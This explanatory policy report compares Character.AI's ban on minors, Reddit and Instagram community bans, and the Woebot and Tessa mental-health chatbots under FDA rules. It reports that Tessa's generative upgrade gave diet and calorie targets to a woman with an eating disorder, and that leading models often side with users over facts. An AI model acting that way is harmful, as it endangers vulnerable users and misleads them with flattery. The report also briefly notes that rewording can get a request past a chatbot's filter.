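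There is little public evidence on how many teenagers got past the checks. The model is harder to get past than a request for a date of birth, because a single lie isn't enough. But a child who knows how it works could talk to different characters or borrow an older sibling's account. In some places, the ban also started before the checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that Character.AI introduced age assurance there in early 2026, some weeks after the ban was supposed to apply. Until then, the company had relied mainly on what users said about themselves.

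Better age estimates may also increase a company's legal exposure. Colorado's privacy law places extra duties on platforms that know, or wilfully disregard, that a user is a minor. Georgetown Law's *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examined how that standard might apply to Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok. A company that runs every account through an age model will find it hard to claim it didn't know about the users flagged as likely minors.

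### Where the teenagers went

Some of the banned teenagers moved to worse platforms. The best evidence is the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), for which a reporter interviewed four developers of small chatbot platforms. After the ban, teenagers on Reddit asked one another for alternatives, and developers joined the threads to advertise. Dennis Colley, whose site HereHaven opened in January 2026, said he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

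Many of these sites check age with a tick box. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a suicide partner. On OpenCharacter, users could plug in models with their safety training removed. Another site, Seewa AI, told users that their conversations were encrypted, but its only developer read them. It also sent emails to inactive users, including one saying that their companion missed them.

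eSafety questioned Character.AI and three of the larger alternatives, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. It found that none of the three alternatives directed users who wrote about self-harm to crisis support, and that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff. In the earlier formula, h_alt is probably higher than h_now for a teenager who moves to one of these services.

The share who moved, m, is much less clear. OpenCharacter's founder claims 100,000 users, which is half a percent of Character.AI's monthly total, and some of them will be adults or people who had never used Character.AI. Seewa had about 400 users. Other teenagers may have switched to ChatGPT, gone back to friends or lied about their age. The Bureau's interviews show that some users migrated, but accounts from four developers with products to sell can't show how common this was.

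Rules that cover the whole market would leave children fewer bad chatbots to switch to. Australia now requires companion chatbots to keep sexual and other unsuitable material from children, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for defying a direction to comply. Chub AI withdrew from the country, and Nomi promised further age checks. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported, meanwhile, that Meta was suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide. But a regulator can pursue four known companies much more easily than dozens of sites of the kind one person can build in three weeks.

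### How users described the loss

One teenager wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." A 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with the bots, according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Another teenager had used the app for comfort when friends and a therapist were unavailable. But TechCrunch's *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* found teenagers on the platform's Reddit forum who were disappointed but thought the company was right.

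In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to be by teenagers. The writers often knew that their companion was artificial but still described guilt, obligation or grief. They also described lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and withdrawal from other people. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the collection can't show how common these experiences are. But it suggests that the teenagers who would suffer most from losing a companion may also be those it was harming most.

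Adults have reacted in similar ways. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, under regulatory pressure. Users still had their companions but felt that the companions had become someone else, and some mourned them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, the communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users. Many described the loss as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another platform.

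| | Character.AI, under-18s | Replika | Soulmate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ended | Open-ended chat | Erotic role-play | The whole service |
| Main reason | Lawsuits and regulators | Regulators | Organisational changes |
| Notice | About four weeks | None | About a week |
| Help with the change | Shrinking time limit, readable old chats, Stories | None | None |

Advance notice seems to help. In an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, people who were warned before an AI conversation ended felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. By that standard, Character.AI handled its ban better than the other two companies handled their changes.

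### Measuring the cost of taking a companion away

The most systematic evidence is in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which compiles 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 where a platform changed or ended something that users' relationships with an AI depended on. The cases include Character.AI's ban, Replika's change and the Soulmate shutdown. Safety or compliance was a reason in 15 cases, commercial or organisational trouble in 11 and ordinary product development in five. One case is counted under two reasons.

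Two researchers independently coded each case for four risks. The first, which the paper calls relational discontinuity, was that the change removed or sharply restricted something that sustained the relationship. The others were that the change affected an especially vulnerable group, that the platform failed to explain it in advance, and that users got no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental-health resources.

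Nineteen of the cases had a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. The researchers gathered 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 forums about the platforms, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They used existing classifiers, based on words and short phrases, to label each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thinking. They used a separate word list to measure the emotional tone of grief.

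They then fitted an interrupted time-series model, which projects the earlier pattern forward and measures how far reality departs from it. In simplified form, for each day:

expression = baseline + trend + outside influences + jump + (change in trend × days since the change)

The last two terms apply only after the change. "Outside influences" are estimated from three forums that the changes should not have affected, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If distress rose everywhere that week, the model should not attribute the rise to the platform. It estimates all 19 cases together, so the estimates for cases with little data also draw on data from the others.

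The results are changes in odds. If the classifier had flagged 2% of posts for suicidal expression beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%.

| Expression | Jump after an average change | 95% interval | Further difference if the relationship lost something that sustained it | Further difference without transition help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% | +45.6% | None clear |
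| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% | None clear | None clear |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% | +12.3% | None clear |
| Loneliness | None clear | | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | None clear | | +9.7% | +7.7% |

The interval for suicidal expression includes zero, so the average rise is likely but not certain. Do and colleagues kept this result because it passed a different test, based on the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign.

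The 45.6% figure means that the before-to-after odds ratio for suicidal expression was 1.456 times as high for changes that disrupted the relationship as for changes that didn't. If the 19 cases had the same mix as the full 30, the odds rose by about 23% in the first group and fell by about 15% in the second. The 11.5% average therefore probably understates the rise after the changes that users cared about most.

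Some of these effects faded quickly. The extra loneliness after changes without transition help shrank by 3.8% a day, and at that rate would disappear in about ten days. Stress also eased. But depressive expression rose by a further 1.4% a day where a platform had explained the change badly.

Retraining a model can also limit users' relationships with a chatbot. The list includes four changes to the underlying model and five cases in which a platform narrowed what the chatbot would talk about, such as romance for teenagers. It also includes OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o and its routing of sensitive chats to other models. The researchers coded all five cases of narrowing as limiting the relationship, but only one of the four model changes. That suggests changing how a companion answers often limits the relationship less than forbidding a subject does, although four cases are not many.

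### What the study leaves out

The study measures what people write on Reddit, not whether they are ill or safe. Regular posters in a forum about one app are probably more attached to it than most users. After a change, calm people may post nothing while upset people post repeatedly, which would raise the average distress in posts without anyone feeling worse. A classifier that works from short phrases may also struggle to distinguish a suicidal post from an exaggerated complaint that the update makes someone want to die.

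It is also hard to apply the results to the ban on under-18s. The paper does not name the 19 cases in the statistical analysis, which mix safety measures with commercial shutdowns. People may react differently when a company goes broke than when it tells them the product was bad for them. The study found no clear extra effect for vulnerable groups, but only nine of the 30 cases involved one, so this is weak evidence that teenagers cope as well as adults. The model also uses only one start date for each case. Character.AI's users heard the news on 29 October and lost chat in late November, so if the later date counted as the start, the model would include a month of distress in the period it treats as normal.

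Most importantly, the study counts only the costs. A ban might prevent a death or a year of worsening isolation, and neither would show up in 14 days of Reddit posts. To weigh the two sides, the earlier formula needs another term. Let c be the one-off harm of the transition, and let h_after be the average harm rate once users have settled elsewhere or gone without. The ban repays its cost after a time of

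c / (h_now − h_after)

provided that h_after is lower than h_now. Take the earlier invented rates as yearly ones, with harm falling from 2 to 1.4 per thousand users. If the transition itself harmed 1.2 per thousand, the ban would come out ahead after two years. New users have no relationship to lose, so for them c is roughly zero. A company could therefore close sign-ups to minors immediately and give existing users longer to leave, at the price of leaving the most attached teenagers exposed for longer.

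### California's veto

Two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, California came close to restricting minors' access by law. Assembly Bill 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating; having sexual conversations; offering therapy without professional supervision; and putting validation of the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

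Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim, but argued that restrictions this broad might amount to a total ban on minors using conversational AI, and that teenagers need to learn to use the technology safely. Hours earlier he had signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires procedures for responding to suicidal users and extra protections for minors.

The wording partly supports his objection. "Not foreseeably capable" is an extremely strict standard for a system that can say almost anything, and the ban on excessive validation would have been especially hard to meet. Given how often Cheng and colleagues found leading models siding with users, probably none of those models would have qualified. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, added that an operator could be liable if its model gave ordinary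 healthy-eating tips to a child with an undisclosed eating disorder.

Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that sponsored the bill, replied in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that the bill only required companies to meet basic safety standards before offering companions to children. It blamed the veto on industry lobbying and promised to try again in 2026. Supporters had also argued that the harms came from design choices, which companies can change.

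The bill's definition supports them more than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message. The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers the user's information to keep them engaged, asks unprompted questions about their emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. That could include ChatGPT at the time. But the definition seems to require all three features, so a company could have kept a homework helper available to teenagers by removing one of them. As Newsom said, probably no leading companion would have passed the test, but he was probably wrong that this had to end minors' use of AI altogether.

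*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. It opposes age verification and blanket bans, preferring parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. *It’s Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) uses Character.AI as an example to argue for legal duties in place of voluntary commitments.

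Character.AI's later history favours the second view. Harrison Dupré reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) that the company was bankrupt by October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, one would-be buyer has bid $10 million for assets including the app and users' past conversations. The ban was the old management's policy, so a new owner could let teenagers use open-ended chat again unless a court, a settlement or a regulator requires it to keep the ban.

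## Instagram's and Reddit's bans on harmful communities

Outsiders can rarely see where people go after a chatbot turns them away, because the conversations are private. Restrictions on social platforms are easier to study because most of the posts are public. In 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and Reddit closed hateful forums in 2015 and 2020. Researchers compared users' behaviour before and after these restrictions. They found that some users quit, many adapted and stayed, and a small group moved to less moderated sites, where some became more extreme.

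### Misspelt hashtags on Instagram

Pro-eating-disorder communities treat anorexia and bulimia as a way of life rather than an illness. After press coverage of "thinspiration" blogs in February 2012, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced restrictions within about three months. Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags and put warnings on others. Users could quickly get around a block by inventing a new tag, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap".

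Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used altered spellings of restricted tags. Georgia Tech's summary, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that posts under the altered tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider eating-disorder community did. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) showed in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* that the misspellings grew more common over time. They note that distinctive language can build solidarity, so spellings first used to avoid a filter may have come to signal membership.

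The study can't show that banning words "makes it worse", as the university's headline claimed. People who learn a coded tag are probably more committed, and perhaps more ill, than people who type the ordinary word. If the block put off casual searchers, the remaining users would look worse on average even if total harm had fallen. Nobody counted the people who searched for a blocked tag, found nothing and gave up.

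Not everyone who uses an altered tag is promoting an eating disorder. On TikTok, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) found 61 uses of the misspelt tag "anarecovry", 55 of them alongside the ordinary tag "recovery". Other users hid the abbreviation "ED" in the name of the singer Ed Sheeran. In *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024), GPT-4 summarised the descriptions of videos with such tags, and many were about recovery or mental-health awareness. A description can disguise a harmful video, but these examples suggest that a filter aimed at harmful content can also push people who want to get better into using coded language.

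Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable but adding links to help organisations, and having the search box suggest terms related to recovery.

### Who left Reddit and who stayed

Volunteers run Reddit's forums, which are called subreddits. In 2015 the company closed several for harassment. The largest was r/fatpeoplehate, a forum with more than 150,000 subscribers for mocking photographs of overweight people. Another was for racist abuse. Reddit left the members' accounts open.

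Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, matched everyone who had posted at least five times in either forum with users of related forums that stayed open, based on account age, votes received and number of posts. About 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting after the ban, compared with 10% of their matches, so the ban probably drove out roughly one user in ten. The gap was smaller for the racist forum, 19% compared with 16%, but its members were also more likely to delete their accounts.

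Users who stayed on Reddit used far fewer hate words after the bans. The researchers compiled lists of terms typical of the two forums and checked by hand which were hateful. The difference in usage between the banned forums' members and matched users shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Some of this fall is automatic, because the earlier figures include posts in the forums that Reddit then closed. More convincing evidence is that hate words did not rise significantly in the forums where displaced users became more active. Users set up copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks.

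In June 2020 Reddit changed its rules on hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums. Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Ban*, followed nearly 17,000 regular users of the 15 most popular ones for seven months before and after. They used software to score how toxic these users' comments were outside those 15 forums. They found that 15.6% of the users left Reddit, and that those who left had mostly been more toxic than those who stayed. Among those who stayed, toxicity fell by 6.6%.

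About 5% of users became much more toxic, with scores rising by more than 0.1, compared with a typical pre-ban score of about 0.14. The same team's follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison group from three large forums that stayed open. Only about 2% of that group left, so the ban more likely caused most of the departures. But the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%. Most of the users who became much more toxic did not post more or attract more replies, so their effect on other people was probably limited.

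*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) conflicts with Cima and colleagues' finding on departures. It covers 189,000 people who had commented at least once in 112 of the forums closed in 2020. They were no more likely to leave Reddit than other users, and the heaviest users of the banned forums commented 5–10% more elsewhere on the site. The two studies probably conflict largely because they define a user differently. Cima and colleagues required a comment in a banned forum every month for four months, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko included people who had commented only once and had little reason to leave.

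| Study | Left Reddit | Left in the comparison group | Language of those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, r/fatpeoplehate | 21% | 10% | Hate words down 91% |
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues, racist forum | 19% | 16% | Hate words down 81% |
| Cima and colleagues, 2020 ban with comparison group | 15.6% | About 2% | Toxicity down 4.1% |
| Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2020 ban | No clear difference | | Slurs down about 20% |

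The last column looks inconsistent partly because the studies measured different things. Someone who stops using a forum's favourite insults but still swears at strangers would improve a lot by a count of hate words but hardly at all by a toxicity score. The 20% figure is probably the best guide to whether people behaved differently, because it excludes the banned forums and holds when comparing users within the same discussion, so people weren't just moving to politer places. It could still miss new coded insults, although the word list included common misspellings.

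Reddit's users mostly complied, while many Instagram users got around the ban. One likely reason is that Instagram blocked a word and Reddit closed a forum. A new hashtag takes no effort to create, but a new forum has to attract enough people to be worth visiting, and by then the company has usually noticed it. Di Lizia and Shevchenko looked for signs that the banned communities had regrouped on Reddit. Members replied to one another more often for about a week after the ban, then stopped.

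### The minority who moved elsewhere

Many of those who left went to Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many users moved there after Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and, in 2018, r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory.

| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
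|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 30% |
| Used both sites | About 15% | Under 30% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 20% |
| Left Reddit without joining Voat | About 16% | Over 20% |

These estimates are rough because they assume that a surge of new Voat accounts came from the banned forum, and that people who kept the same username behaved like those who changed it. Still, the two communities clearly differed. The researchers suggest that mocking strangers was a casual pastime for many who did it, while QAnon was part of its followers' identity.

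The table also gives a rough idea of m, the share of users who move to an alternative. With the invented harm rates used earlier, a restriction backfires once m passes a third. About 19% of r/fatpeoplehate's users joined Voat at all, which is well below a third. For r/GreatAwakening, whether m passes a third depends on whether people who used both sites count as having moved.

People who moved usually posted less but more harshly. Among accounts that Monti and colleagues could match, the share of toxic comments rose from 25% to 35% for r/fatpeoplehate and from 28% to 36% for r/GreatAwakening. Some of these people may have become more extreme, while others may just have said what Reddit's moderators would have removed.

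Some communities built their own websites. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who blame women or society for their lack of a partner. After the moves, both had fewer users, posts and newcomers. The number of people posting each day in the r/The_Donald community fell by about 65% from its earlier average. Toxic posts about the group's usual targets became more common on its new site, but the researchers found no significant change in toxicity among the incels.

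Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, warns against judging migration by how much people talk about it. The Voat community matching r/fatpeoplehate went from 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before the Reddit ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. Messages about moving between the sites rose from about 7 to about 260, but their share fell from 3.8% to 0.6% because newcomers mostly talked about other things.

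After the r/GreatAwakening ban, activity on Voat rose almost tenfold. Complaints about censorship and other reactions to moderation made up a slightly larger share of the conversation, but talk of moving did not clearly rise. Arrivals, talk of moving and the wider reaction therefore don't always rise together. Ahmed did not match individual users across the two sites, and one person coded the 609 messages behind the estimates, so the small percentages are uncertain. Still, the same caution about using talk of moving to measure migration applies directly to Character.AI's ban. Reddit threads in which teenagers ask for alternatives show that some wanted to move, but not how many did.

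### How far the comparison applies to advice

Users can get round a chatbot's refusal to discuss certain topics in the same way as Instagram's hashtag block, by changing the words. This is probably easier with a chatbot, because a misspelt hashtag is useless until other people learn it, whereas someone asking for advice only has to find one wording that gets past the filter and still gets a relevant answer.

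The Reddit studies also support the earlier suspicion that the most attached users are the most likely to move after a restriction. Users whom Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could trace from r/The_Donald to its new site had posted an average of 127 times in the preceding four months, compared with 37 for all of the forum's users.

The comparison fails because switching chatbots is easier than moving a community. A ban on a community takes away its members' audience. To rebuild it, they have to agree on a new place and persuade enough others to follow, which helps explain why the successor sites were smaller. A person seeking private advice needs only another chatbot, which works just as well if nobody else switches to it. The share who move could therefore be much higher than on Reddit. Companion chatbots are a partial exception, because their users lose a particular character and a shared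 history that a new app may not be able to recreate.

Anyone with a suitable computer can download a model and run it privately, without turning to another company. Websites can close or tighten their rules, and some QAnon users who had moved to Voat later had to move again. But no company can withdraw a model that is already on someone's laptop, and no regulator will see the conversations. Setting one up takes some effort, so people in distress late at night will probably rarely do it, but the option limits what any ban can achieve.

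A private conversation with a chatbot also has no other members to influence how the user behaves. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that displaced Reddit users behaved better partly because the forums they joined had their own norms and moderators. With a chatbot, the only comparable influence is how the model answers.

Finally, hate speech hurts other people, so Reddit improved when an abusive user left, even if that user was no better off. Bad personal advice mainly hurts the person who asked for it. If someone with suicidal thoughts stops using a chatbot, the company's figures may improve while the person is in more danger. Instagram's bans on eating-disorder communities are therefore a more relevant precedent for personal advice, because the people posting in them are often the ones at risk, although the effects of Reddit's bans have been measured much better.

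## Woebot and Tessa: scripted chatbots and the regulation of mental-health apps

A company can stop its chatbot from giving forbidden advice by writing every reply in advance. Early mental-health chatbots worked this way, including Woebot, which taught exercises for low mood and anxiety, and Tessa, which aimed to prevent eating disorders. Both did modestly well in trials. Tessa shut down in 2023 after its operator added AI-generated answers and the chatbot recommended a diet to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Woebot closed in 2025, and its founder blamed the cost of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

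### How a scripted chatbot works

A scripted chatbot works rather like a telephone menu. Its designers write a stock of replies and a set of rules for choosing among them. The user taps a button or types a message. A classifier sorts each typed message into a fixed set of categories, such as "can't sleep" or "argument with partner", and the rules select the reply for that category at that point in the conversation. The classifier may use machine learning, but it doesn't write the replies.

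A scripted chatbot sends only prewritten replies, which makes a limit on its scope very reliable. If it has 3,000 replies, a clinician can read them all in a few days and delete any that mention dieting. After that the chatbot can't recommend a diet, whatever the user types. A language model builds each reply from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 word fragments, which gives 10^500 possible replies of 100 fragments. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones for anyone to read. Instructing the model to avoid dieting makes diet advice less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the instruction fails once in 10,000 replies, a service that sends 100,000 replies will still recommend about ten diets.

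Someone has approved every reply in a scripted chatbot, but a reply may still not fit the user's situation. Suppose the woman with the quarrel tells the chatbot about the phone, the shouting and the man in the doorway. The classifier might label her message "argument with partner", and the chatbot might then offer an exercise in seeing the other person's side, which could be good for most people in that category but bad for her.

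Some products combine the two designs. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model talks to the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. This works because the dangerous part of the conversation is the dose, which designers can leave to the algorithm. It would be much harder to separate out the risk in personal advice, because it lies in the wording itself.

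### What the trials found

In 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile published the first trial of Woebot. They randomly assigned 70 students to either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book about depression. Depression scores fell further in the Woebot group, with an effect size (d) of 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average Woebot user ended with a lower depression score than about 67% of the e-book group. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no clear difference between them. The trial was small and short, and Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

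Tessa's trial was ten times as large. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions its 700 participants. All were women at high risk of an eating disorder, and the researchers compared Tessa with a waiting list. Worries about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, with an effect size of about 0.2 at both three and six months. By the same reckoning, the average Tessa user did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list. That benefit is small, but a program that costs almost nothing per user can be worth offering even so.

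Comparing a treatment with a waiting list makes the treatment look better, because people who are waiting may put off doing anything else about their problem. At an FDA meeting in November 2025, the psychiatrist John Torous raised this concern about studies of digital mental-health tools in general. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reviews such studies, agreed that it was valid. She said the tools help most when people are getting no other care.

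The evidence for generative chatbots is newer and more disputed. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth reported a randomised trial in which his team's generative chatbot, Therabot, strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental-health treatment. Part of the disagreement may be about what the trial tested, which was a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, which would be hard to do for a consumer app with millions of users.

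Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write the training examples by hand. This is behavioural training. It uses some of the same skills as writing a script, but the examples only influence Therabot's replies rather than determining them as a script would.

### How Tessa came to recommend a diet

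Tessa began as a research project funded by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St Louis, helped lead the team that built it. In WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), she said her team had used only prewritten replies because AI wasn't ready for Tessa's users. The company Cass ran the chatbot for NEDA free of charge.

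In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. That October Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. The advice soon disappeared. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said it came from the prewritten script, not the new feature, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, scripts can contain harmful advice too. But once someone spots a bad line in a script, deleting it protects every later user, which is not true of a bad answer from a language model.

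NEDA then made Tessa more prominent. On 31 March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers by email that the charity would close its helpline, which had run for more than 20 years and served tens of thousands of people a year. She wrote that NEDA would begin to "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, and named Tessa. The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023) reported that NEDA had dismissed four helpline workers that month after they formed a union. Thompson later described the closure and the promotion of Tessa as separate decisions.

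In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa offered tips on healthy eating. When she asked for more, it suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Becker's, Tessa also recommended weekly weighing and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers, but it warned against rapid weight loss and suggested seeking professional advice.

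Many doctors would give an overweight patient much the same weight-loss advice that Tessa gave. It was dangerous because of who was asking, so a general filter for harmful content would probably have let it through. Tessa's disclaimer and its referral to a professional did not make a calorie target safe for someone with anorexia.

NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. Thompson at first suspected sabotage. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she said the arrangement with Cass had not allowed generative replies. She also told VentureBeat, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that NEDA had seen nothing similar among Tessa's 5,289 users. That claim is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's complaint, which NEDA had passed on seven months earlier. Conversations from before the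 upgrade also provide no evidence of whether the generative version was safe.

People who needed the helpline lost both it and Tessa within weeks. NEDA still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of resources, but neither offered conversation. Nobody seems to have tracked where the helpline's users went, so the harm from the closure is unknown, though it could well be larger than the harm from Tessa's diet advice.

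### Who controls later changes

Three organisations shared responsibility for Tessa. The university team had designed and tested it, NEDA recommended it to the public, and Cass could change the software. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the new feature. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about the feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. Either way, NEDA was recommending Tessa based on a trial of a version without the new feature.

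A contract could have prevented this by requiring Cass to give notice of any change to how Tessa produced its replies and letting NEDA or the researchers veto it. NEDA would also have needed a way to detect an undisclosed change, such as sending the chatbot the same hundred test questions every week. Because a scripted chatbot draws on a fixed stock of replies, one unfamiliar sentence would have revealed the upgrade.

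The FDA handles the same problem in medical devices with a predetermined change control plan. According to TechInformed, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and the effects it expects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and changes that fit the plan can then go ahead without a new application. Replacing a script with a generative model would presumably not fit, because it changes what the product is.

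Apps that rely on another company's language model are more exposed than Tessa was, because the supplier can update the model and change how the app answers without the app company doing anything. Keeping the app on one version of the model helps until the supplier retires that version. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked for ideas on how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, including through contracts and technical controls. The agency has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. Device makers would still have to evaluate the finished device.

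### Why Woebot closed

Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021 the FDA gave a separate Woebot product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review of promising devices but doesn't authorise their sale. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported in April that the consumer app would close on 30 June. Users had about two months' notice and could download their conversations before the closure, which were more generous terms than users got in any of the companion-app changes described earlier.

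Alison Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) summarises an interview in which she said this had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Generative AI made it worse, because the FDA had issued no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

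The founder's explanation of why her product failed is incomplete. The FDA didn't order Woebot to close, and the app had operated for eight years without authorisation, according to a notice in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*. Authorisation would have allowed the company to claim that Woebot treated an illness, which is valuable mainly because it can lead to insurance coverage. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, told the November meeting that insurers tend to cover prescription apps that the FDA has cleared, but don't yet cover standalone conversational tools. Woebot could pay for trials and an application in the hope of insurance money, or keep competing for consumers as an unreviewed app. By 2025 that meant competing with ChatGPT, which was free and could talk about anything.

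### How the FDA separates devices from wellness products

US law defines a medical device largely by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or condition. Since 2016 the law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA judges intent mainly by the maker's claims in labels and advertising, so one app can count as a device while another with identical conversations does not.

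Products between those two groups may meet the definition of a device but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Venable (2025) gives motivational tips as an example of general wellness, and building skills to manage anxiety as an example of low-risk mental-health software.

| What the maker offers | How the FDA treats it | FDA review before launch |
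|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims | Currently outside its device rules | None |
| An app with motivational tips | Not a medical device | None |
| An app that teaches skills for managing anxiety | Enforcement discretion | None in practice |
| An app that claims to treat depression | Medical device | Required, usually with clinical trials |

Like the state bans on advertising AI therapy, this line is easy to enforce, but providers can avoid it by wording their claims carefully. NEDA promoted Tessa as a "prevention resource" for eating disorders, and preventing a disorder is a medical purpose on a literal reading of the law. If NEDA had described the same chatbot as a course in body confidence, it would have looked like a wellness product.

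The FDA updated its wellness policy in January 2026. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains that wellness products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The new policy covers wearable devices but, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes, doesn't specifically address AI. A company that sells a generative wellness chatbot therefore has little more guidance than Woebot had.

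### What the FDA has said about generative tools

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts how to evaluate generative AI mental-health devices. The committee considered a hypothetical AI therapist that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The patient in the example had repeatedly refused to see a human therapist but was willing to try software, so the realistic alternative was no therapy.

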